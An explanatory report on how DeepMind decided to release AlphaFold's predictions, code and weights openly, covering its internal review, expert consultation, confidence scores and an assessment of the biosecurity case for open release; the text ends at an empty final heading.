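# DeepMind's account of how it decided to release AlphaFold

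## What did DeepMind release, and when?

AlphaFold is DeepMind's artificial intelligence system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind is a London laboratory within Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has been called Google DeepMind since 2023. It published AlphaFold 2, the second version of the system, in July 2021. Over the following year, it made more than 200 million of the system's predictions available to anyone for free.

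*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, a post on DeepMind's website dated 14 September 2022 (the 2022 account), explains how the company decided to release AlphaFold. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Pushmeet Kohli, Lila Ibrahim, Dawn Bloxwich and Sasha Brown wrote it, as "we", about 14 months after the first release. Kohli had also co-written the paper that introduced the database of predictions. They were therefore writing in retrospect and had a stake in how the decision looks. The 2022 account is good evidence of the reasons DeepMind gives for what it did, and weaker evidence that those reasons determined the decision in 2021.

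### Proteins and the prediction problem

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, and they carry out nearly every task in a living cell. DeepMind explained in *AlphaFold* (2020), its announcement of the system, that each chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Kahn (2021) noted in *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* that most drugs work by binding to a pocket of a very specific shape on a protein. Knowing the protein's shape therefore helps chemists design drugs.

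Measuring a protein's shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, one of the most accurate methods, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from how the rays scatter. Finding conditions in which a protein will crystallise can take a great deal of trial and error. Cryo-electron microscopy, which images flash-frozen proteins, has sped up the work, but most known proteins still have no measured structure. Varadi, Anyango and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, counted just over 180,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, the worldwide archive, after some 65 years of work, covering about 55,000 distinct proteins. By then biologists had catalogued almost 220 million protein sequences, so they knew the shape of roughly one in 4,000.

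Researchers had tried since the 1970s to compute the shape from the sequence instead. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested such attempts every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out, and the organisers compare each prediction with the measured structure. The main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.

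At CASP in 2016, the best scores for the hardest proteins were about 40. The first AlphaFold reached a median of 58.9 on the hardest class in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 across all the proteins and 87 on the hardest, 25 points above the next best entrant. The organisers worried that DeepMind might have cheated, and one of them set an extra test, a membrane protein whose structure experimenters had failed to work out for ten years. AlphaFold 2's model was good enough for them to work it out. The organisers announced an AI solution to the 50-year-old challenge of predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 solved the prediction of the finished shape, but how a chain physically folds into that shape remains an open question.

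Much of AlphaFold 2's evidence comes from evolution. The system first gathers the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across many relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. A module called the Evoformer passes this evidence through 48 successive neural network blocks, refining an estimate of which amino acids lie close together. Eight more blocks turn the estimate into positions in space. Kahn reported from DeepMind's paper that accuracy dropped substantially when the system had fewer than 30 related sequences.

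Accuracy can vary considerably along a single chain, so each prediction includes a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for every amino acid. Varadi and colleagues class 90 and above as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and anything under 50 as very low. A very low score often marks a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. A second measure, the predicted aligned error, gives the expected error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another, because two halves of a protein can each be predicted correctly even when the predicted angle between them is unreliable.

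### The sequence of releases

DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code. A week later, it opened the AlphaFold database with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public body that already ran several of biology's main data archives.

| Date | Release | Structures in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2021 | Method paper in *Nature*, with source code | Database not yet open |
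| 22 July 2021 | AlphaFold database: human proteins and those of 20 other species | Over 360,000 |
| December 2021 | Most of Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the UniProt sequence archive | Under 1 million |
| January 2022 | Species on World Health Organization priority lists | Nearly 1 million |
| 28 July 2022 | Nearly all catalogued proteins | Over 200 million |
| November 2022 | Correction of faulty structures (version 4) | 214,683,829 |
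| October 2025 | Update to match a newer UniProt (version 6) | 241,070,489 |
| September 2026 | New viral data and themed collections | Over 260 million |

The first batch came from AlphaFold v2.0, as Varadi and colleagues state in the paper that introduced the database. Everything added since has come from AlphaFold 2 or from AlphaFold-Multimer, its variant for complexes of several proteins. Some reference works wrongly attribute the first batch to AlphaFold 1, the 2018 system.

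The species counts in that paper add up to 365,198 structures, of which 23,391 are human. Many of the other species are standard subjects of laboratory or crop research, such as the mouse, the fruit fly and maize. The list also includes the organisms that cause tuberculosis, Chagas disease and the deadliest form of malaria, so DeepMind published protein structures of human pathogens from the first day. It deliberately expanded its coverage of pathogens in January 2022. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes that addition as a set of proteomes "relevant to global health". A proteome is the full set of proteins that an organism makes.

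By far the largest expansion came in July 2022. Stroe (2022), in *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science*, put the increase at about 200 times. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had promised over 100 million structures a year earlier in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world’s hands*, the post that launched the database in July 2021 (DeepMind's site now dates the post 2022). The final total was about twice that. A numerical bug had spoiled about 4% of the structures, which would be more than 8 million. The November 2022 correction replaced them, although the faulty files remain available as an older version.

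The database has grown less since then than its totals suggest. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold version 6 release notes*, the update added 65.7 million proteins and removed 39.3 million that UniProt had retired. The other 175 million entries kept their existing coordinates, so most of the database still consists of predictions from 2022.

The newest material comes partly from outside DeepMind. In February 2026 EMBL-EBI began accepting collections from other research groups, provided they used AlphaFold 2. The first collections, listed in EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, included over 17 million bacterial structures and over 435,000 structures of viral proteins, which were still missing from the database in 2023. Millions of protein complexes followed in March. The total on the front page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* was over 260 million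 after the September 2026 update, up from 241 million, and the bacterial structures account for most of the rise.

### Predictions, code and weights

"Releasing AlphaFold" can mean publishing its predictions, its code or its weights, and each lets users do different things. The predictions are already computed, so a biologist can type in a protein's name and see its shape within seconds, without programming. The code is the instructions for building and running the neural network. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and without them the code predicts nothing useful until somebody repeats the training.

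DeepMind made its trained weights available too, although Kahn wrote on the day the code appeared that outside scientists would still have to train the network themselves. Hassabis's post launching the database a week later also pointed readers to a notebook on Google's Colab service, which needed a trained network to predict a structure from any sequence a user entered.

The licences also differed. The predictions are under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell them as long as they credit the source. The code is under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that also permits commercial use. DeepMind at first released the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, so a drug company could read the code but could not legally run the trained model on its own proteins for profit.

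DeepMind later lifted that restriction. Version 2.1.2 changed the license for the weights to CC BY 4.0 without changing the weights themselves, according to the project's change log, Google DeepMind's *Releases*. The order of the log's entries places the change between the release of AlphaFold-Multimer in October 2021 and the database expansion of July 2022. A copy of the project's instructions that Alvarez kept on the Pasteur Institute's code server has the old and new wording side by side.

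The change log contains no reason for the switch, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mention neither the restriction nor its removal. A commercial motive for the restriction seems more likely than a safety one, since a ban on commercial use limits law-abiding companies but does little to deter someone who intends harm. The release was somewhat less open in its first months than the 2022 account's phrase "open source code" suggests.

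### Open, staged or managed

Protein structures are dual use, meaning that people can use them to help or to harm. The shape of a bacterial toxin might help one researcher design an antidote and, in principle, help someone else make the toxin more potent. The release is therefore a matter of biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops against large-scale biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

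A developer can publish a dual-use system in several ways. Open release lets anyone download and use the data, code or model, and it is practically irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Under managed access, the developer runs the system as a controlled service or gives it only to approved users, with limits on use. DeepMind later took this route with AlphaFold 3. It first offered a restricted web server, and Data Phoenix reported in *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* that it then offered the weights to academics on request.

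In a staged release, a developer releases a system in steps, so that it can use what happens after each step to decide on the next. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model from the American company OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August while it and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse.

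DeepMind released the AlphaFold structures in stages, first a few hundred thousand, then a million, then 200 million, and each instalment was open to everyone from the day it appeared. Anyone with a Google account can download the complete collection, about 23 tebibytes, without being vetted. Varadi and colleagues estimated in their 2023 paper that the download takes roughly two and a half days on a fast connection.

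The timetable looks more like a production schedule than a series of safety checks, and there is no sign that DeepMind used the intervals between releases to decide whether to continue. It announced the 100-million target on the day the database opened, and the launch paper of November 2021 set out the order of later additions. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the company's review committee endorsed "a set of AlphaFold releases", and they describe no separate decision before the expansion of July 2022.

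Pausing between instalments of the database would have offered little protection. Once the code and weights were public, anyone with suitable computers could predict the shape of a protein that the database did not yet cover. The later instalments added convenience, which Varadi and colleagues argue matters a good deal, because a lookup takes seconds while a fresh prediction may take hours, and many biologists are not at ease with scientific software. The database therefore let more people use AlphaFold 2's results. DeepMind made the more consequential choice in July 2021, when it let outsiders run the system on any sequence they liked.

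## How did DeepMind decide what to release?

DeepMind says its staff worked from a written list of principles, took advice from outside experts, and brought the result to an internal committee, which endorsed a package of releases. Almost all the evidence about this process comes from the company's own people, and it is more reliable about which steps DeepMind took than about how much each one mattered.

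### The principles and the committee

DeepMind's Operating Principles list what it commits to in its research and what it refuses to pursue. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set out all ten in the illustrations to their post. Six are commitments: social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, sharing knowledge responsibly, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The other four rule out weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

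In the title of its 2022 account, DeepMind credits these principles with helping to define the release, but in the text it never ties a particular principle to a particular choice. The refusal to work on weapons has little bearing on AlphaFold, which was not designed as a weapon. "Sharing knowledge responsibly" could justify publishing everything or holding something back. The refusal on overall harm matters most here, and applying it requires estimating the benefits and harms and comparing them.

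DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee (IRC) met every two weeks to review projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security experts, engineers and policy staff. They could suggest ways to broaden a technology's benefits, identify areas of research to change or slow, and flag projects that needed outside advice. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues give no example of a project that the committee slowed or stopped.

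The committee probably still exists under another name. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, a "longstanding internal review group" co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) write in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, another DeepMind document, that the council had worked with research teams since before the 2021 release. If the council is the old IRC, Ibrahim now co-chairs the body whose review she and four co-authors publicly described in the 2022 account.

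DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold's risks late in the project. Hassabis said in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that work began roughly the day after the team returned from its 2016 Go match in Seoul. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, staff analysed the risks in the run-up to the 2020 CASP contest, when they realised that the system might solve the problem. They asked how AlphaFold could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. DeepMind had largely built the system by then, so the review could influence how to release it but hardly whether to build it. An earlier review would have had less to examine, because the early AlphaFold 2 was less accurate than its predecessor for six months to a year.

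### Advice from over 30 experts

Many of the questions were outside the staff's expertise, so DeepMind consulted over 30 "field leaders" in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Griffin and colleagues recall that in 2020 discussions of AI and biosecurity were rare and often involved only a handful of people, so the company cannot have had many specialists in both to choose from.

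DeepMind cited the outside review before it published the 2022 account. Wodecki (2022), in *AI Summit 2022*, reported that Colin Murdoch, the company's chief business officer, mentioned it at a London conference in June of that year when asked about the Royal Free case. In that case, the UK's data protection regulator found in 2017 that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it shared patient data with DeepMind. The company therefore had a reputational reason to seek outside opinions and mention them in public, though it may also have wanted the advice.

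Descriptions of the group differ. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) describes it as "30+ biosecurity & bioethics experts" and doesn't mention biologists or human rights specialists. The difference matters because 30 specialists in biosecurity and bioethics would be a broad base for a judgement about misuse, while a mixed group of 30 might have included only three or four people qualified to make it. The fuller description from 2022 deserves more weight than one line on a slide, but neither source gives the number of experts from each field.

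Kavukcuoglu and colleagues group the advice under three themes, beginning with the balance between benefit and harm. They write that DeepMind started out cautious and considered both accidents and deliberate misuse, including how AlphaFold might combine with other technologies. Through the discussions, staff came to think that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers would remain. Many of the experts also argued that a tool useful to so many fields would do the most good if it were free for everyone.

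The case for open release depends on both claims, that AlphaFold is widely useful and that its marginal risk (the risk it adds to what people could already do without it) is low. Wide usefulness alone would not be enough to decide the question if the marginal risk were substantial, but if that risk is close to zero, any restriction hinders researchers and adds almost no safety. DeepMind accepted both claims and chose free access, but said future advances would need their own careful evaluation.

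### Keeping the uncertain predictions

The second theme, confidence measures, led to the clearest change of plan. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to include them and advised on how to display the uncertainty.

AlphaFold 2 already included the confidence score. Hassabis told Scientific American that the team wanted biologists to know which parts of a prediction to rely on without having to understand machine learning. The score, called pLDDT, is AlphaFold's estimate of the percentage of distances between an amino acid and its neighbours that would match the measured structure, averaged over several tolerances. A pLDDT of 90 for an amino acid means that an estimated 90% or so of those distances are right.

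An imaginary protein of 400 amino acids shows what was at stake. The advice on each band comes from a 2023 paper by Varadi and colleagues, and the last column is invented.

| pLDDT | What the prediction is good for | Amino acids in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Detailed work, such as studying a binding site | 240 |
| 70 to 90 | The general path of the protein's backbone | 80 |
| 50 to 70 | Cautious use only | 30 |
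| Below 50 | Very little, as the stretch probably has no fixed shape | 50 |

If DeepMind had cut everything scoring below 70, it would have removed 80 of the 400 amino acids and left gaps in the chain. Biologists could not have told whether AlphaFold had failed there or the protein has no fixed shape. Hassabis said about 30% of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus are thought to be disordered, and many of those are involved in disease. For people who study these proteins, a very low score is a useful clue that a region may be disordered.

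Filtering out whole proteins by their average score would have worked no better. Suppose the amino acids in the four bands average 95, 80, 60 and 35. The whole protein then averages about 82, well within the confident range, even though one amino acid in eight is in a stretch with no reliable shape. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not say which kind of filter DeepMind had in mind or what threshold it would have used.

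Biologists outside the company agreed that the scores were essential. Perrakis and Sixma (2021), in *AI revolutions in biology*, warned three months after the release that naive use of the predictions could lead to "blatantly wrong mechanistic models". One of their examples is CENP-E, a protein whose long, flexible stalk appears stretched out in electron microscope images. AlphaFold's model crumples the stalk into a ball, which the database colours orange to mark low confidence. They also describe a different problem with Mad2, a protein that changes shape when it binds a partner. AlphaFold predicted the bound shape for Mad2 on its own. The score for each amino acid rates only the shape AlphaFold predicted, so users can't tell from it that the protein has another.

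A numerical bug in the July 2022 expansion produced some faulty structures. Varadi and colleagues report that these structures, about 4% of the total, had correspondingly low pLDDT scores, so a user who followed the guidance would have distrusted them even before the November correction.

Low scores thus pointed to an error that DeepMind had not foreseen, but the episode is weak support for keeping uncertain predictions. Filtering out low-scoring predictions would have kept most of the faulty structures out of the database. The low scores could also mislead, since a biologist might have taken a score lowered by a computing error as a sign that the protein had no fixed shape. The faulty files were still in the database on 14 September 2022, when DeepMind published its account praising accurate confidence measures.

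DeepMind ran fewer models per protein for most of the July 2022 predictions than for the earlier ones. For the curated Swiss-Prot sequences and the selected proteomes, it ran five models on each protein and published the most confident result. It ran only one model on each of the other proteins.

### Help for underfunded fields

The third theme of the discussions was fairness, including how AlphaFold might widen gaps between scientific fields. Free predictions help most where laboratories have the money to follow them up. Research on neglected tropical diseases, which mainly affect poorer parts of the world, often lacks that money. The experts urged DeepMind to offer hands-on support and seek partners in such fields.

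DeepMind partnered with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit working on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, both caused by parasites. Hassabis explained why in an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. He said that drug companies see little money in these diseases and the non-profits that study them have few resources, so a ready-made protein structure lets the non-profits go straight to looking for drugs.

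Another partner, the Centre for Enzyme Innovation, is developing enzymes that break down plastic waste. This work fits the theme less well, since plastic pollution is not a disease of the poor and the centre belongs to a British university. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues list the centre among groups in "underfunded areas" without saying how DeepMind chose it. They also give no figures for the money or staff time either partner received, so it is hard to judge how much difference this part of the advice made.

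The IRC endorsed the releases based on this input. The package consisted of the scientific papers with their code, the notebook for predicting new structures, the database and the partnerships. It also covered design details, such as prominent labels for high and low confidence and a display that people with colour vision deficiency can read.

### Gaps in the account

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not name the experts, and neither do Murdoch, Hassabis, or Griffin and colleagues. Readers therefore cannot check the experts' qualifications, their ties to DeepMind or whether they consider the summary of their advice accurate. The statement that "many experts argued strongly" for free access also doesn't explain what the others argued. A group of 30 that included biosecurity specialists might well have had one or two members who disagreed, and their reasons would be among the most useful things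 to publish.

The 2022 account neither includes nor mentions a written risk assessment, whereas Griffin and colleagues describe a formal ethics and safety assessment for AlphaFold 3 that the council reviewed. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also do not say what finding would have led the IRC to refuse or restrict a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review was demanding or was always likely to end in approval.

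The account also gives no dates for the consultation or the endorsement, so it is unclear whether the July 2022 expansion had its own review. Hassabis's recollections help a little. He told Abram that at a meeting in 2021 the team was planning a server where scientists would submit a sequence and get a structure back, which had been the usual arrangement in the field for some 40 years. Hassabis did a rough calculation on his phone. At ten seconds per protein, the 200 million known proteins would take one machine about 63 years, so 60 or so machines could finish in about one. He proposed predicting all the structures and putting them online free, which he thought would probably take less effort than setting up the server.

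A film crew happened to record the meeting. The Express Tribune says that in the scene, now widely replayed, Hassabis "casually suggests" running AlphaFold on every known sequence and releasing the results. DeepMind kept to the plan, and Hassabis says in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that it predicted all 200 million structures over the course of a year.

This recollection suggests that the scale of the database came from a quick calculation about speed and convenience. Hassabis does not mention the IRC, the experts or misuse in the interview, but this is only weak evidence about their role, because Abram asked him about a dramatic moment, not governance. The committee may have considered the idea before or after the meeting, and a review body normally endorses plans that other people propose.

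Of the options DeepMind staff have described, the abandoned server was the closest to managed access. Users would have had to send their sequences to DeepMind, which could have recorded requests or declined some of them. Hassabis cites effort and usefulness to scientists as the reasons for dropping it. DeepMind also published the code and weights, which would have removed that control even if it had kept the server.

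### Other reasons for openness

Before the first release, DeepMind had committed to some form of sharing. "We pledged to share our methods and provide broad, free access", Hassabis said in a statement that Kahn quoted on 15 July 2021, calling the paper and code a first step towards keeping that promise. Kahn added that the company had talked about a query service for academics and perhaps drug companies but had not yet announced one. A week later EMBL (2021), the parent laboratory of EMBL-EBI, announced the database. In its statements that month, DeepMind presented the release as keeping a promise, and it emphasised principles and review later.

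Pressure from scientists is another plausible reason for the release, but it is hard to separate from the consultation because the biologists DeepMind consulted belonged to the field that wanted the system. They were experts, but they also had a professional interest in the answer. By DeepMind's own account, then, the demand for open access was part of the evidence the IRC considered.

Competition may have affected the timing. RoseTTAFold, a similar system from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, appeared as a preprint in mid-June 2021. *Science* published the finished paper on 15 July, the same day *Nature* published DeepMind's. That autumn, Perrakis and Sixma noted that the public could download both systems, including the trained code for making new predictions. Once a comparable tool was free, keeping AlphaFold's code secret would have had little commercial or safety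 benefit.

*Nature* received DeepMind's manuscript on 11 May, about a month before the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared, so the preprint cannot have prompted DeepMind to write up its method. It could still have hastened publication or strengthened the case for including working code. It is a much weaker explanation for the database, which went far beyond matching a rival.

Alphabet could also give the structures away and still hope to profit from later steps in drug discovery. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, to build on AlphaFold, and told Abram that a protein's structure is only a small part of finding a drug. These motives are compatible with the ethical ones in the 2022 account, but they gave DeepMind several reasons to favour open release whatever the experts advised. The release alone therefore cannot show how much influence the review had.

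### What became of the refusals

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described the Operating Principles as consistent with Google's AI Principles, which in 2022 also ruled out weapons and surveillance. DeepMind's own limits appear to go back further. According to The Verge, Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google the year before prevented some uses of its technology.

In February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had first set out in 2018 (Fortune, 2025). Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the revised principles in Google's post *Responsible AI* without mentioning the removal. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The Office of US Senator Markey complained in a letter to Google that the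 post's closest acknowledgment of the change was a vague commitment to responsible AI.

Google's current *Our AI Principles* does not list applications that the company will not pursue, and it does not mention weapons or surveillance. Two of DeepMind's four refusals have rough counterparts in it. Instead of refusing to cause overall harm, Google commits to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google also uses international law and human rights as standards for oversight, whereas DeepMind had ruled out work that breached them. Google (2026) reaffirmed the revised principles in its next annual report on responsible AI.

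It is unclear whether DeepMind formally withdrew the Operating Principles. Its Responsibility and Safety Council now evaluates research, projects and collaborations against "our AI Principles".

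## Was open release as safe as DeepMind judged?

DeepMind consulted outside experts and concluded that releasing AlphaFold openly would make it hardly any easier to cause harm. That judgement still looks sound for AlphaFold 2 itself. It is harder to defend if it also has to cover what other people could build from the published method, a question DeepMind left to later reviews.

The safety argument has four premises:

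- AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein whose sequence the user already has, and does not design new proteins.
- Anyone trying to cause harm with proteins faces many practical barriers, and AlphaFold leaves most of them in place.
- About 200,000 measured structures were already public, some of them from pathogens.
- Free access would greatly benefit research.

If the premises about design, barriers and public information hold, the marginal risk is small, and the benefits make a small risk worth accepting. Only the barriers and the benefits appear in the 2022 account. Griffin and colleagues set out the premises about design and public information in May 2024, while defending the release of AlphaFold 3, so it is unclear how much either influenced the decision in 2021.

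### Prediction and design

A biological design tool reverses AlphaFold 2's task. The user describes a shape or function, and the tool generates new sequences that might have it. According to Griffin and colleagues, biosecurity specialists have concentrated on these tools because they or their successors might help someone engineer more harmful toxins or more transmissible pathogens. AlphaFold 2 does not generate sequences, so the premise is accurate about the product.

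In practice, prediction and design are closely linked. Protein designers need to know whether a proposed sequence would fold as intended, and a good predictor can weed out many failures before anyone makes the protein in a laboratory. The published code also gave other groups a working example of a neural network that handles protein shapes well. Griffin and colleagues accept part of this, writing that AlphaFold has a "shared intellectual lineage" with design tools and has supported progress in protein design.

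Protein design has since advanced quickly, and the field has moved well beyond predicting the shapes of existing proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a later model that generated a working fluorescent protein sharing only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. The review cites an estimate that natural evolution would have needed more than 500 million years to produce that much difference. The model comes from a separate line of work, language models trained on proteins, so AlphaFold does not deserve most of the credit for the result.

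A review confined to AlphaFold could therefore miss part of its effect. Reviewers of a predictor can set design tools aside as different products, and reviewers of a later design tool can treat the methods behind it as already public. Each review may be reasonable on its own, but both leave out the predictor's contribution to the risk.

DeepMind replies that the tools are "substantively different" and that each needs its own biosecurity approach. That works well for DeepMind's own projects, because the company can review each one, but less well for a published method. Universities and other companies can build on AlphaFold without any comparable review, and DeepMind's committee has no authority over them.

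How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the open release. Even without AlphaFold's code, design researchers would have had its rival RoseTTAFold, though David Baker's group had drawn on ideas that DeepMind presented at CASP in 2020 to build it. Withholding AlphaFold's code in 2021 would probably have slowed design tools a little. Keeping the method secret from the start might have slowed them more, while doing much more harm to science.

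### Barriers to causing harm

A predicted structure is a computer file, and anyone misusing it would still need biological expertise, equipment and much laboratory work. Griffin and colleagues add that some specialists consider AI design an unlikely route to an attack, because it is technically complex and simpler methods exist. They also note that the development and use of biological weapons have been extremely rare since the international convention against them took effect in 1975.

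A survey of legitimate researchers by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein offers indirect evidence about the barriers. In it, 29% of structural biologists said they never trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, and another 42% said they usually did not. Only 6% trusted them that much always or most of the time. The figures are quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is highly critical of the AI industry. If specialists still check AlphaFold's output experimentally, someone with less skill could hardly avoid doing so.

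Experience in drug discovery supports the same conclusion. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill said that structure prediction is "only one piece of a very large puzzle", and that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would barely change its pace. Many of those bottlenecks would also slow someone trying to do harm. But a drug has to be safe and effective in patients, and a weapon doesn't have to meet that standard, so slow progress on medicines somewhat overstates how hard it would be to do harm.

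The barriers may also fall, and because the release can't be reversed, its safety depends on their lasting. Griffin and colleagues discuss the worry that large language models could help an attacker find information or troubleshoot experiments. They cite research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found in 2024 that planning a biological attack was beyond the models it tested. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence about today's models. DeepMind did consider how AlphaFold might interact with future technologies, but the 2022 account doesn't estimate how long the barriers would last.

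### What was already public

The measured structures in the Protein Data Bank include proteins from viruses and other pathogens. *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses* (Lytras, Ghafari and Grove, 2026) counts about 34,000 viral structures in the archive, roughly a quarter of them from two viruses, SARS-CoV-2 and HIV-1. Biologists had long considered it normal and useful to publish such structures.

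This premise is in some tension with the claim of large benefits. DeepMind released about a thousand times as many structures as the archive held, and it called the release valuable precisely because most proteins had no known structure. It can hardly treat such a large addition to public knowledge as trivial when assessing risk.

The two claims are compatible only if the new structures help researchers much more than they help attackers. They plausibly do, because biologists study a huge range of proteins and any new structure may be useful to some of them. An attacker needs only one way to do harm, and the best-known dangerous agents were already among the most studied, so the existing archive was more useful to a potential attacker than its small size suggests. This argument rests on plausibility, and DeepMind published no analysis comparing what AlphaFold added for each group.

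Other predictors have since made AlphaFold much less distinctive. Lytras and colleagues count more than 772 million predicted structures in Meta's ESM Metagenomic Atlas, and Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026) reports on a successor model, ESMFold2. Withdrawing AlphaFold today would accomplish almost nothing, but that cannot justify the 2021 decision, because these resources came later, in a field that AlphaFold had already changed.

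### The missing viral proteins

The AlphaFold database came to include 30 priority pathogens, but Lytras and colleagues write that it "systematically excluded" viral proteins at its launch. The exclusion was not necessarily a biosecurity precaution by DeepMind and EMBL-EBI.

The maintainers' publications do not support that assumption. In their 2023 paper, Varadi and colleagues list viral proteins among the sequences the database does not cover. The other exclusions are technical, such as chains shorter than 16 amino acids, very long chains and sequences with non-standard amino acids. The paper describes all these limitations as "under discussion" and does not explain why viral proteins were left out. When EMBL-EBI announced the first viral collections in 2026, it spoke of filling gaps for organisms with limited sequence data but did not explain the original omission either.

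The database seems more likely to have left out viruses for technical reasons than for security. Viruses mutate quickly, so AlphaFold 2 often has few recognisably related sequences to work from. Some viruses also make several proteins as one long chain that enzymes later cut apart, which is hard to fit into a database with one structure per catalogue entry. DeepMind did block a small number of viral sequences on AlphaFold Server in 2024, so it came to regard some of them as sensitive. But a security policy would probably not have excluded every harmless plant virus while including the tuberculosis bacterium.

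Other researchers soon filled the gap with DeepMind's own model. In *BFVD*, Kim, Levy Karin and colleagues (2024) describe the Big Fantastic Virus Database, which they built mainly at Seoul National University. An existing resource had grouped more than three million viral sequences by similarity, and they took one representative from each group. After splitting the longest chains into fragments, they had 351,242 sequences. They predicted the shape of each with AlphaFold 2 running inside ColabFold, a faster and simpler package.

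The predictions took about one GPU-year, the work that a single graphics processor does in a year. The team ran them over several weeks on 4 to 14 processors, which many university departments could afford. Each structure took about a minute and a half on average.

The results were less accurate than for most cellular proteins. Half of the sequences had fewer than 30 known relatives, and the median pLDDT was about 70, on the border between low and confident. Kim and colleagues then searched a large public collection of genetic data for more relatives and ran those sequences again, which improved 36% of the predictions and raised the median to 74. More than 60% of the structures had little or no resemblance to anything in the AlphaFold database or the Protein Data Bank, so the collection added a lot of new information.

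Other groups did similar work. Viro3D, from the University of Glasgow, contains over 85,000 proteins from more than 4,400 human and animal viruses. In a review, Lytras and colleagues count eight large virus collections with about 4.4 million predictions in total, most of which appeared within a single year. Joe Grove, who co-wrote the review, runs the laboratory behind Viro3D and so has an interest in how the field sees these collections, but the totals are easy to check because the data are public.

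The Big Fantastic Virus Database and Viro3D supplied the viral structures that EMBL-EBI added in February 2026. The AlphaFold Database now also credits a third viral set. According to its front page, users whose protein is missing can generate their own prediction with the open source code.

The virus collections confirm that leaving items out of a database restricts very little once the model is open. The omission presumably slowed mostly biologists with ordinary research questions. For more than four years, virologists had to make their own predictions, which Kim and colleagues describe as demanding in time and resources. If anyone intended the omission as a safeguard, it would have delayed a competent attacker by less than a week.

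### The record of misuse

In September 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was "not aware of any misuse or harm related to AlphaFold" and was continuing to watch for it. In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no credible report that anyone had used, or tried to use, a biological design tool to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. They also cited a 2023 study by Moulange and colleagues that found no publicly recorded attempt.

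These statements offer reassurance about some kinds of harm but almost none about others. If AlphaFold had made misuse easy and common, somebody would probably have noticed within three years. But DeepMind can do little to monitor how people use the model. Those who download the code run it on their own machines, and the company never sees the sequences they enter. A failed attempt might leave no public trace, and a government that uncovered one might keep it secret.

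A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that a release creates a 2% chance each year of a serious attack. The chance of three years without one would be about 94%, almost as high as if there were no risk. If the annual chance were 50%, three quiet years would happen only one time in eight. The record up to 2024 is therefore enough to rule out a very large risk with some confidence, but not a small risk of catastrophe, which is what biosecurity specialists mostly worry about.

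The case for safety depends much more on the barriers and what was already public than on the absence of reports. DeepMind made its judgement before there was any record to consult, and nothing in the record since then is a reason for it to change that judgement.

### Measured benefits

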